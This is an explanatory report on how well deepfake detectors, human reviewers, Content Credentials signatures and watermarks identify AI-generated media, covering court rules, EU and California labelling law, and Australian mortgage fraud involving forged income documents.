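In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Most of the material came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. The AUC of free, open-source detectors, a measure of how well they separate fakes from genuine material, was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on the collections their developers had used. One video detector caught half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the genuine videos. One audio detector flagged every clip as fake. Background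 music, which forgers often add, cut the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18 per cent.

Commercial products did better, but none of the 22 that Chandra and colleagues tested reached 90 per cent accuracy. The best correctly classified 78 per cent of videos, 89 per cent of audio files and 86 per cent of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the products were partly scored against their own results. When the team could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

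Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported similar results for political fakes in *Fit for Purpose?*. In September 2025 they ran nine commercial tools on 232 images from social media and three on 173 videos. Because 86 per cent of the images were fake, calling every image fake would have been 86 per cent accurate, and only four of the nine tools beat that. None of the three video tools beat the equivalent figure of 81.5 per cent. The most accurate image tool, Reality Defender, was right 93.5 per cent of the time. Its published scores imply that it missed 11 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of the 32 genuine images, a sample too small to measure a false-alarm rate precisely. Blurring or compressing the files further made little difference to most detectors, probably because social media had already degraded the files.

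The hardest recent test of detectors used footage of wars, disasters and other crises. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips and gave the opening frame of each to nine video generators to produce a fake continuation. They set the thresholds of seven conventional detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the real clips. The detectors then caught, on average, between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging 5 per cent of files at random would have caught 5 per cent of them.

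Larger models that can describe what they see did somewhat better on unshared clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 63 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. Liang and colleagues also simulated the clips spreading across social media. Models trained specifically to spot generated video caught 46 per cent of the fakes before the simulation and 1.4 per cent after it.

### What an alarm is worth

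Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Let p be the share of files that are fake, t the share of fakes the detector catches, and f the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

If 1 per cent of files are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files, then out of 10,000 files it will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, will be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one genuine file in a hundred.

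Chandra and colleagues did not list false-alarm rates for the commercial products, but their published figures are enough to calculate them. The last column shows what share of alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of files were fake.

| Best commercial detector for | Fakes caught (per cent) | Genuine files wrongly flagged (per cent) | Alarms that would be right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 77 | about 21 | about 4 |
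| Audio | 84 | about 7 | about 11 |
| Images | 79 | about 4 | about 17 |

How often a detector's alarms are right depends heavily on the share of fakes among the files it checks. A fact-checker looks only at files that someone already doubts. If half of those are fake, the detector in the invented example is right in 95 per cent of its alarms. A platform that scans every upload checks mostly genuine files, so it would accuse hundreds of honest users for every ninety fakes it caught.

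### Judging by eye and ear

People without software detect deepfakes little better than chance. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers covering about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error that included 50. Accuracy was highest for audio, at 62 per cent, and lowest for text, at 52.

Many of the fakes in those papers are cruder than the ones people see now. In tests by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 69 per cent of the crisis videos from freely downloadable generators as fake, but only 53 per cent of those from commercial ones. They recognised 41 per cent of the videos from Seedance 2.0. The generated clips that fooled all five reviewers numbered 633, and on those the conventional detectors had an average AUC of 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

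The trained analysts on Chandra's team had time to investigate each file. They searched for the original, read fact-checkers' reports and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of step with speech. Their leader rechecked a tenth of the files and disagreed with the first judgement on fewer than 10 per cent of them. Chandra and colleagues infer that an analyst should be right at least 90 per cent of the time, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong.

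### Forensic teams

Few newsrooms have such analysts. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, therefore set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with specialists in synthetic sound and pictures. When someone submits a suspicious file, the specialists examine it with their own tools and judgement and send back an explanation that journalists can publish.

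*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a year of cases, including some in which the files had lost too much detail for detection tools to work. One clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran was a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. A video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture was too low in resolution for a conclusive result.

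In other cases specialists corrected or went beyond the software. A detector flagged a video offered as evidence against protesters in Georgia, but specialists found that it had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle, which an editor had added to point out something relevant to the case. For a leaked call attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team generated its own AI copy of his voice and compared it with the recording. A native Spanish speaker trained in linguistics used rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic. Other files contained Khmer or Libyan Arabic, which several detectors had never been trained on. The specialists didn't speak those languages, so they had only the software's output to rely on.

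WITNESS also has its own standard for detectors, the Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection benchmark, based on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and specialists. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak explain that a tool that scores well in a laboratory can still be useless to a fact-checker who cannot interpret "78 per cent likely AI" or whose language was left out of the training data. The benchmark's six criteria include performance on degraded files and a clear account of what the tool cannot analyse. It is a checklist that gives buyers questions to ask but no error rate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends filling this gap with tests in real-world and high-stakes conditions and against people trying to evade detection.

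A detector's speed matters as much as its accuracy. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that everything on the internet happens in the first 90 seconds. On a live video call he can wait five seconds for an answer, which gives his software hundreds of frames to analyze, but ten minutes would be too long. He expects reliable detection to come sooner for calls than for files, because an impostor on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while someone forging a file can work on it all day.

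Farid looks for a flaw that many generators share and that survives compression, then builds a test for it. This lets him explain his conclusion to a jury instead of saying that something is fake "because the computer told me so." Forensics played no part when someone cloned Farid's voice and called a lawyer who was working with him on a sensitive case. The call appeared to come from Farid's number, but the lawyer grew suspicious and called him back to ask whether it had been him. The two then agreed on a code word.

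### Who pays for detection

Many of the best detection tools are commercial because businesses buy them to protect themselves. Farid's company, GetReal, sells software that monitors Zoom, Teams and WebEx calls for impostors. Incode, one of the tools in the test of political fakes, was designed for identity checks and rejects pictures without a large enough face. Nobody with the money to build a detector for Libyan Arabic phone calls has as strong a reason to do so.

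Public and charitable money has paid for some detectors. Lin and colleagues tested three from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and each missed more than 80 per cent of the fake images. The programme had ended and its detectors may no longer receive updates, which matters because generators change every few months. TrueMedia.org offered its detection service free, with funding from the charity Camp.org.

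Companies that sell detectors also have an interest in test results. Lin and colleagues report that several companies claim accuracy above 98 or 99 per cent, but four of the tools they tried scored below 65. Chandra and colleagues tested products from companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop, but their contracts barred them from disclosing which product got which score. A newsroom choosing between those companies can learn that the best video detector was 78 per cent accurate and the third best 59, but not who made either. Lin and colleagues named the products they tested, but subscription costs kept them from repeating the test as the tools changed.

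Farid testifies about fakes in court and sells software that finds them, so he gains if people trust detection. But he admits that keeping false alarms low is the hardest part, and he compares a tool that raises too many to a car alarm in the street, which everyone ignores.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana called a video of one of his own speeches a deepfake. Specialists from the Rapid Response Force concluded that it was authentic but found this hard to demonstrate, because they could only point to the absence of the visible flaws that a fake may contain. Wojciak and anlen write that false claims that something was made with AI are rising even faster than AI manipulation, though they support this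 with cases rather than counts.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or saw it on video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician urged supporters to rally against the opponents spreading the story.

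When people had only read about the scandal, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician among supporters and opponents. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing. When participants had seen video, the denials had little effect. The denials did not lower general trust in the media.

The video result is the least certain, because the experiments predate generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. If people believed video mainly because it was hard to fake, they may by now treat it much as the participants treated a written report. The experiments also measured support immediately after a single denial, whereas a real politician faces reporters who keep producing evidence.

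### When someone challenges a recording in court

American courts set a low bar for admitting a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A witness who was present can testify that the recording is accurate, or someone who knows the speaker can identify the voice. The other side may still argue that the recording is fake, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

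Lawyers have tried to use the liar's dividend there too. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the victim's family relied on a recorded 2016 interview in which Elon Musk praised the safety of the company's self-driving software. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recording was genuine and pointed out that Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, in California, called the argument "deeply troubling." She reasoned that accepting it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public. She did not need a detector because Musk was available to ask, and she tentatively ordered him to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements.

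In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video of a supposed witness with a blurry face, a flat voice and expressions that repeated every few seconds. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that AI had generated it. On September 9, 2025 she dismissed the whole case as a penalty, and she later refused to reconsider. She had noticed the flaws by watching the video, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen with a better fake.

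The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered two changes. In August 2025 it published one of them, proposed Rule 707, for public comment, which closed in February 2026. The rule would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert. It concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, not suspected fakes, but it would presumably cover a detector's score, so a party could no longer simply hand the jury a printout that read "97 per cent likely AI."

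The second draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes directly, and the committee kept it in reserve instead of publishing it alongside Rule 707. It would require a party who calls a recording an AI fake to produce evidence before the judge looks into the claim. If that party succeeded, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. An accusation without evidence, like the one Tesla's lawyers made, would fail at the first step. A detector's result might be enough to pass that step, so a tool that wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings could sometimes help a party challenge a real one.

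## Signed photographs and videos: Content Credentials and watermarks

The specialists who examined the Ghanaian candidate's speech could report only that they had found no signs of forgery. A signature made at the moment of recording would have given them positive evidence that it was genuine. The main standard for such signatures is Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now oversees it. AI companies also use it to mark what their programs generate.

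### How a camera signs a photograph

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes what a camera that supports the standard does after a news photographer takes a picture of, for example, a flooded street.

The camera runs the image data through a formula that produces a short number called a hash. With SHA-256, a common formula, the hash is 256 binary digits long, whatever the size of the photograph. The hash works as a fingerprint because changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same hash.

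The camera then writes a set of statements about the photograph, such as details of the camera and a small copy of the picture. It lists these and the hash in a record called the claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device:

signature = Sign(private key, claim).

Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make one. The camera embeds the statements, the claim and the signature in the JPEG file.

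Anyone, including a forger, can generate a pair of keys, so an organisation called a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that a key belongs to, for example, a certain manufacturer's camera. The C2PA maintains a trust list of approved authorities.

When a reader opens the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program computes the hash again and tests whether

hash of the photograph = hash in the claim, and

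Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true.

The program also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list and had not been revoked when the camera signed the photograph. An independent time-stamp can establish the signing date, so the signature can still be checked long afterwards. The program then shows the reader who signed the photograph and what the camera recorded about it.

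If a newspaper crops the picture, the hash changes and the camera's claim no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second claim, with a new hash and a note that someone cropped the image. It signs the new claim with its own certificate and keeps the camera's claim with it. A reader can then trace the picture from the camera to the newspaper. If a program along the way does not support the standard, the record of changes breaks at that point.

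### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The signer is usually a device or program, so the signature does not normally name the photographer. Under the specification, developers should not make "value judgments" about whether a file's history is good or bad, and their programs should report only whether the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering.

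None of this shows that the scene is what it appears to be. The photographer might have staged it, or someone might publish the flooded street under the name of another city. A person could also point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, and the signature would accurately record that the camera took the picture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display.

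The signature is also only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. If someone can make a genuine camera sign data that did not come through its lens, every check in the reader's program will still succeed.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

In late August 2025 Nikon brought its authenticity service, aimed mainly at media organisations, to the Z6III, its first camera to support it. Within weeks Adam Horshack, a photographer and contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, found a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes that let him get a valid signature for a picture the camera had not really taken.

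Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more owners from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack demonstrated the problem with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, which passed validation as a Nikon photograph. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost theirs too.

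Revoking a certificate helps only if the program that checks the photograph also checks for revocations. heise online's *Photo news* notes that some other checking sites kept accepting the falsified images. The camera had signed an image it should have refused, so the pug's hash matched its record and the certificate was genuine, even though nobody had broken the cryptography.

The problem affects more than one manufacturer. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image that a public checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel phone camera. The Pixel app has the highest security rating that the C2PA currently awards.

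### Marks inside the picture

Content Credentials are stored in the file alongside the picture, so they are easy to lose. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found in tests of AI-generated videos that saving one on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the data. A screenshot also lacks the data because it is a new file.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound. Software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Google's watermark, SynthID, covers images, video and audio. Because the pattern is spread across the picture, it can survive copying and moderate editing, but it holds much less information than a signed record. Unlike a signature check, which either passes or fails, a watermark detector estimates how likely the pattern is to be present and can be wrong.

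Watermarking text is harder, because software cannot change a word imperceptibly. One method uses the many points in a sentence where several words would do equally well. At each point, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the AI model chooses more often from one of them. Ordinary writing uses words from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. If marked text uses them 60 per cent of the time, a human writer would reach that share by chance in about one in ten passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), but in only about three in a thousand passages of 200 tokens. Short texts therefore cannot carry a reliable mark of this kind, and paraphrasing a longer text weakens the pattern.

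Checking a watermark also requires the right detector. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature, but a company has reason to keep the details of its watermark secret, because a forger could use them to remove the pattern or add it to a genuine photograph. In October 2025, OpenAI used its detector for the invisible marks in its videos only internally.

Content Credentials and watermarks can work together. The C2PA specification allows an invisible watermark to hold a reference to a signed record in an online store. If someone strips the record from the file, a program can use the watermark to find it in the store, provided that the watermark survives and somebody keeps the store running.

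### Who signs and who marks in late 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) puts the coalition's membership, including affiliates, at more than 6,000. Joining is much easier for a company than building the standard into its products, and support is uneven.

Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened its verification service in December 2026 to individual photographers, who pay for a licence. The service for individuals covers still photographs but not video. Google has built Content Credentials into its Pixel camera and its photo editor.

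Apple launched its own system, Apple Reference Image, in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* how it works on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory works for WITNESS, which has argued for such cameras for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

The phone's image sensor generates its own private key on the production line and never releases it. When the owner switches on Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software can process it. The phone also records the earliest and latest times at which the picture could have been taken. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a "digital negative." If the owner "develops" it, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the signature, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone and turn the data into a viewable picture. Apple then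 signs the picture. If the owner later erases a bystander from the ordinary photograph, the bystander remains in the reference image, and a viewer can compare the two.

Signing at the sensor blocks attacks on the camera's software, but it does not stop someone from photographing a fake image on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem soon after Apple published the design. Gregory writes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks test for pictures of screens.

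In May 2026, OpenAI began combining Content Credentials in its images with SynthID, the watermark of its major competitor Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee, but images and videos from its own AI site did not appear to carry Content Credentials when Indicator tested them in March 2026.

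Detectors have become easier to access. Google first offered its SynthID detector to journalists and other testers in 2025, then built checking into its Gemini chatbot, Search and Chrome. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now offers everyone the detector, which works on files from Google and its partners. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* criticized the requirement to have a Google account to use the checking tool in Gemini.

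### How often platforms show the marks

In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and uploaded it to eight social platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in the description and visible only if they clicked through. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

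Sora also put a visible logo on its videos. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found that tutorials on removing the logo appeared within a week of the app's release. Sora's version for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials.

Indicator ran a larger test over three weeks that autumn. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. Indicator counted 169 correct labels, or 33 per cent.

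Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

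These failures are mostly not technical. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Labelling works when the generator marks its files consistently and the platform looks for the marks. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to support the standard "tomorrow" and lacked only the will to do it. The audits used files from cooperative companies and made no serious attempt to hide their origin, so labelling rates for a forger's videos would be lower.

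### What viewers learn from a label, or from its absence

Research by Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, The Washington Post reports. The finding supports putting labels where people will see them, which YouTube failed to do with its notice. It does not show what people conclude about unlabelled files they see alongside labelled ones, which matters more when most fakes have no label.

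A viewer who gets used to labels might reasonably take an unlabelled video as more likely to be real. How much more likely depends on the platform. Let p be the share of posts that are AI-generated and r the share of those that the platform labels. If it never labels a genuine post by mistake, then

share of unlabelled posts that are AI-generated = p × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r).

The table applies this to the rates that Indicator measured in March 2026, on the assumption that 20 per cent of posts are AI-generated.

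| Platform | AI files labelled (per cent) | Unlabelled posts that would be AI-generated (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67 | about 8 |
| YouTube | about 50 | about 11 |
| TikTok | about 33 | about 14 |
| Instagram | 14 | about 18 |

On Instagram, a missing label would lower the chance that a post is AI-generated only from 20 per cent to about 18. Even on LinkedIn, one unlabelled post in 13 would be AI-generated. Deceptive posts would make up a larger share of these than of AI-generated posts overall, because honest users leave the marks in place.

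Labels can also lead people to confuse "AI-generated" with "false." Someone might use AI to restore an old photograph or to illustrate an accurate article. A signed record can include how AI was used, which a one-word label leaves out.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Providers must ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems generate carry a machine-readable mark and that people can detect them as artificial. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Providers that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

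The rule took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27 gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. The rule therefore now covers all the main image, video and text generators.

Organisations that use AI must tell the public when they publish a deepfake, meaning AI-made or altered images, audio or video of people, places or events that could pass for authentic. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This duty also began on August 2. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that disclosure on obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work should not spoil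 people's enjoyment. The duty does not cover personal, non-professional use of AI, so a private person who posts a fake video of a neighbour does not have to label it under this article, although other laws may apply.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, 2026 that explains how to comply. Companies that sign and follow it benefit from a presumption that they meet the law, while others have to show that their own methods work as well. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises its main demands:

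- Providers must normally use at least two kinds of marking, because no single method is reliable enough. They record the AI origin in signed, time-stamped metadata where the format allows it, and they add an invisible watermark. Texts under 200 tokens need no watermark.
- They must offer a detector, generally free of charge, and must not keep the files that people submit to it.
- By February 2, 2027 they must make their detectors work together, for example through a readable signpost in each file that shows which detector to use.

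The last requirement would help fact-checkers, who currently have to submit a suspicious picture to each AI company's detector in turn. IPTC, in a commentary republished in CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. Providers also promise to keep existing marks, where feasible, when a user uploads a marked file to their systems, and to forbid users from deliberately removing them.

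According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by November 18. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Apple and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list, but the law still applies to them if they offer such systems in Europe.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Unlike the European rule, the act does not cover text.

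In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment that set August 2, 2026 as the act's starting date for AI companies and extended the act to large online platforms and makers of cameras and phones. As signed, it requires the platforms, from January 1, 2027, to make "conspicuously available" any information in a file that could show whether someone altered or generated it with AI. Makers of new cameras and phones must offer signing from 2028. The platform rule covers the step at which The Washington Post's test clip lost its credentials, whereas Article 50 places no such duty on platforms as hosts.

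David Evan Harris, who helped write the California act, told Indicator that its audit confirmed that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. The legal duties are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect.

### Objections and replies

Neither law stops a forger from running a downloaded model with the marking removed, so an unmarked file may be a fake or a real photograph from an old phone. Bandara described a possible "dystopia" in which people have to mistrust every photograph and video until someone proves it real. That would harm anyone whose camera cannot sign its files, which for now is most people.

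The C2PA specification already addresses part of this objection. Signing is optional, and the specification states that it should not make content less accessible to the public. A program that follows it has no grounds for calling an unsigned photograph false. But the C2PA cannot control what editors, courts or viewers infer once signatures become common, and a picture desk that receives ten signed photographs and one unsigned one will probably check the unsigned one more closely. Andrew Jenks, the coalition's executive chair, made a different point in response to The Washington Post's findings. He said that users must be able to see how content was made, and that the industry "must continue evolving" to achieve this.

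Signatures could also endanger witnesses. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner needs people to believe the video but may need to hide who filmed it. The specification recommends that developers let people control what a record includes, and it bases trust on the certificate of the device or program that signed the record. People who want credit can add their names through an "identity assertion," which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as independent of the device's signature. Witnesses can therefore stay anonymous, depending on the software's settings and on whether the device's certificate or the recorded details could identify its owner.

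Apple has gone further in protecting the photographer's anonymity. The signed negative on the phone is specific to that device, but every developed reference image carries the same Apple signature, and the system does not need the photographer's name or location. Gregory particularly credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the identity of the person who took it. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that the guarantee of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, because the negative has to pass through it.

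The C2PA itself manages the trust list that programs can use to determine which signatures count. Its steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Sony, companies that sell cameras, generate AI images or run the platforms on which people see them. A volunteer who writes a free camera app for human rights workers needs a certificate from an authority on the list, or programs that follow the list will not treat the app's signatures as trusted. The specification describes the standard as open and states that others should be able to add information and credentials without the C2PA's approval. A charity can therefore attach its own statement to a photograph, but whether that statement is trusted still depends on the viewer's program.

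Some list is necessary, because without one a forger's own key would be as good as Sony's. The list also lets the coalition drop an authority that certifies insecure products. Apple's alternative leaves the decision to one company. Its servers score each reference image with a private AI model that checks for data Apple's sensors should not produce. If pictures from one camera deviate too far, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. Gregory accepts the secrecy because publishing the model would help forgers defeat it, but the secrecy also prevents photographers from inspecting the test that decides whether their pictures still count as authentic.

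## Forged income documents and Australian home loans in 2026

Australian home loan applicants usually send lenders payslips, bank statements and tax documents, often as PDFs. These files seldom carry a signed record of who made them, so lenders have to judge them by their contents. During 2026, banks came to suspect that borrowers had used false documents to get loans worth A$1 billion or more. They pressed the government to let them check incomes with the tax office.

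### From two whistleblowers to ten banks

The case began in 2025, when two whistleblowers used the Commonwealth Bank's fraud-reporting service to accuse a mortgage broker and one of the bank's lenders of forging income statements. The first came forward in February, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, and by July the bank was reviewing its home loans. It stepped up the review after news of an alleged A$150 million fraud on National Australia Bank (NAB), in which lenders, brokers and estate agents allegedly used inside knowledge to get loans for luxury properties.

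In February 2026 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest home lender, had gone to the police and the corporate regulator about roughly A$1 billion of suspect home loans. Later accounts, such as MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*, mostly repeat the newspaper's reporting.

Other banks then reviewed their own loans. AUSTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, started a joint project called Operation Claw and asked ten banks for data. MPA's *10 banks ordered to hand mortgage data to regulator amid fraud probe* names nine of them, including the four largest and Bendigo and Adelaide Bank. In May detectives charged a former broker and a former banker over an alleged fraud and money-laundering syndicate, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data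 sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026).

In late June the *Australian Financial Review* estimated that the home purchases under investigation were worth about A$4 billion. NAB (2026) confirmed that it had referred several parties to the authorities and had dropped or suspended others. On August 19 AUSTRAC announced that Operation Claw had found suspect loans potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on properties in Sydney.

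### Why the figures differ

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About A$1 billion | *Australian Financial Review*, February | Suspect home loans at the Commonwealth Bank alone |
| About A$4 billion | *Australian Financial Review*, June | Home purchases under investigation, many with loans from the largest banks |
| "Potentially hundreds of millions" | AUSTRAC, August | Suspect loans found in data from ten banks |

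Operation Claw drew on ten banks but produced the smallest sum because it examined few borrowers. According to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*, the analysis covered 2,000 customers linked to 20 brokers, accountants, lawyers and others who had referred loans. Because it examined only one suspicious group, it can't serve as an estimate for the whole market.

The meaning of the A$4 billion figure changed as others repeated it. The Adviser's *NAB calls for national economic crime strategy amid growing mortgage fraud* describes it as the value of home purchases under investigation, while later reports call it lending by the five largest banks. If the first description is right, the loans total less than A$4 billion, because purchase prices include buyers' deposits.

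All three figures measure suspected fraud rather than losses. Early in the year The Nightly, an Australian newspaper, reported that the suspect loans had not yet produced any bad debts, because the borrowers were making their repayments and the banks could sell the homes if they stopped paying. The Commonwealth Bank's A$1 billion was about 0.04 per cent of the A$2.4 trillion that the five largest banks had lent to households.

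This weakens a bank's own reason to check. Suppose one application in 50 contains a false payslip, a check catches 80 per cent of them, and each one missed has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a default that leaves A$50,000 unrecovered. The average loss per missed fake is A$2,500, so checking saves 0.02 × 0.8 × A$2,500, or A$40 an application. A bank that cared only about its own losses would pay no more than that for each check, however large the loan. Lenders check anyway because the law requires them to verify what borrowers can afford.

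Mortgage fraud also harms people other than the bank. A borrower whose income was inflated may be unable to meet his repayments, and a criminal can use a house to launder money. Rigby and Shackell (2026), in *Mortgage fraud*, point out that launderers can look like good customers because they often put down large deposits and repay on time. With unsecured loans, by contrast, fraudsters usually take the money and disappear.

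### What AI did, and what needed no AI

The number of false documents made with AI is not public. When the story broke, neither the Commonwealth Bank nor the authorities had disclosed how AI had been used. AUSTRAC's August announcement lists inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs, invented businesses and money from abroad, but not AI. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, told an industry audience that AI tools could now produce passports, payslips, bank statements and employment histories within minutes, but he was describing the tools' capabilities rather than investigators' findings about these loans.

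Most of the methods in the reported cases are older than generative AI. Rigby and Shackell, who write for the law firm MinterEllison, list stolen identities, shell companies, loans for luxury cars that did not exist, accountants and brokers who took commissions, and bank employees who helped applications get past reviewers. They also list AI-made and digitally altered payslips and tax returns. Brownlee (2026) reports in *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud* that an internal NAB inquiry found accountants, advisory firms and brokers had produced false financial statements.

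Without an image generator, an accountant can sign false accounts and the owner of a shell company can issue a payslip for a job that nobody does. The payslip comes from the employer named on it, so software that looks for signs of tampering would find none.

Thomas told the *Australian Financial Review* that there was a "strong link" between the fraud and funds from China and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific, but AUSTRAC found no evidence of widespread money laundering. Both can be true, because money may leave a country through illegitimate channels without being the proceeds of another crime.

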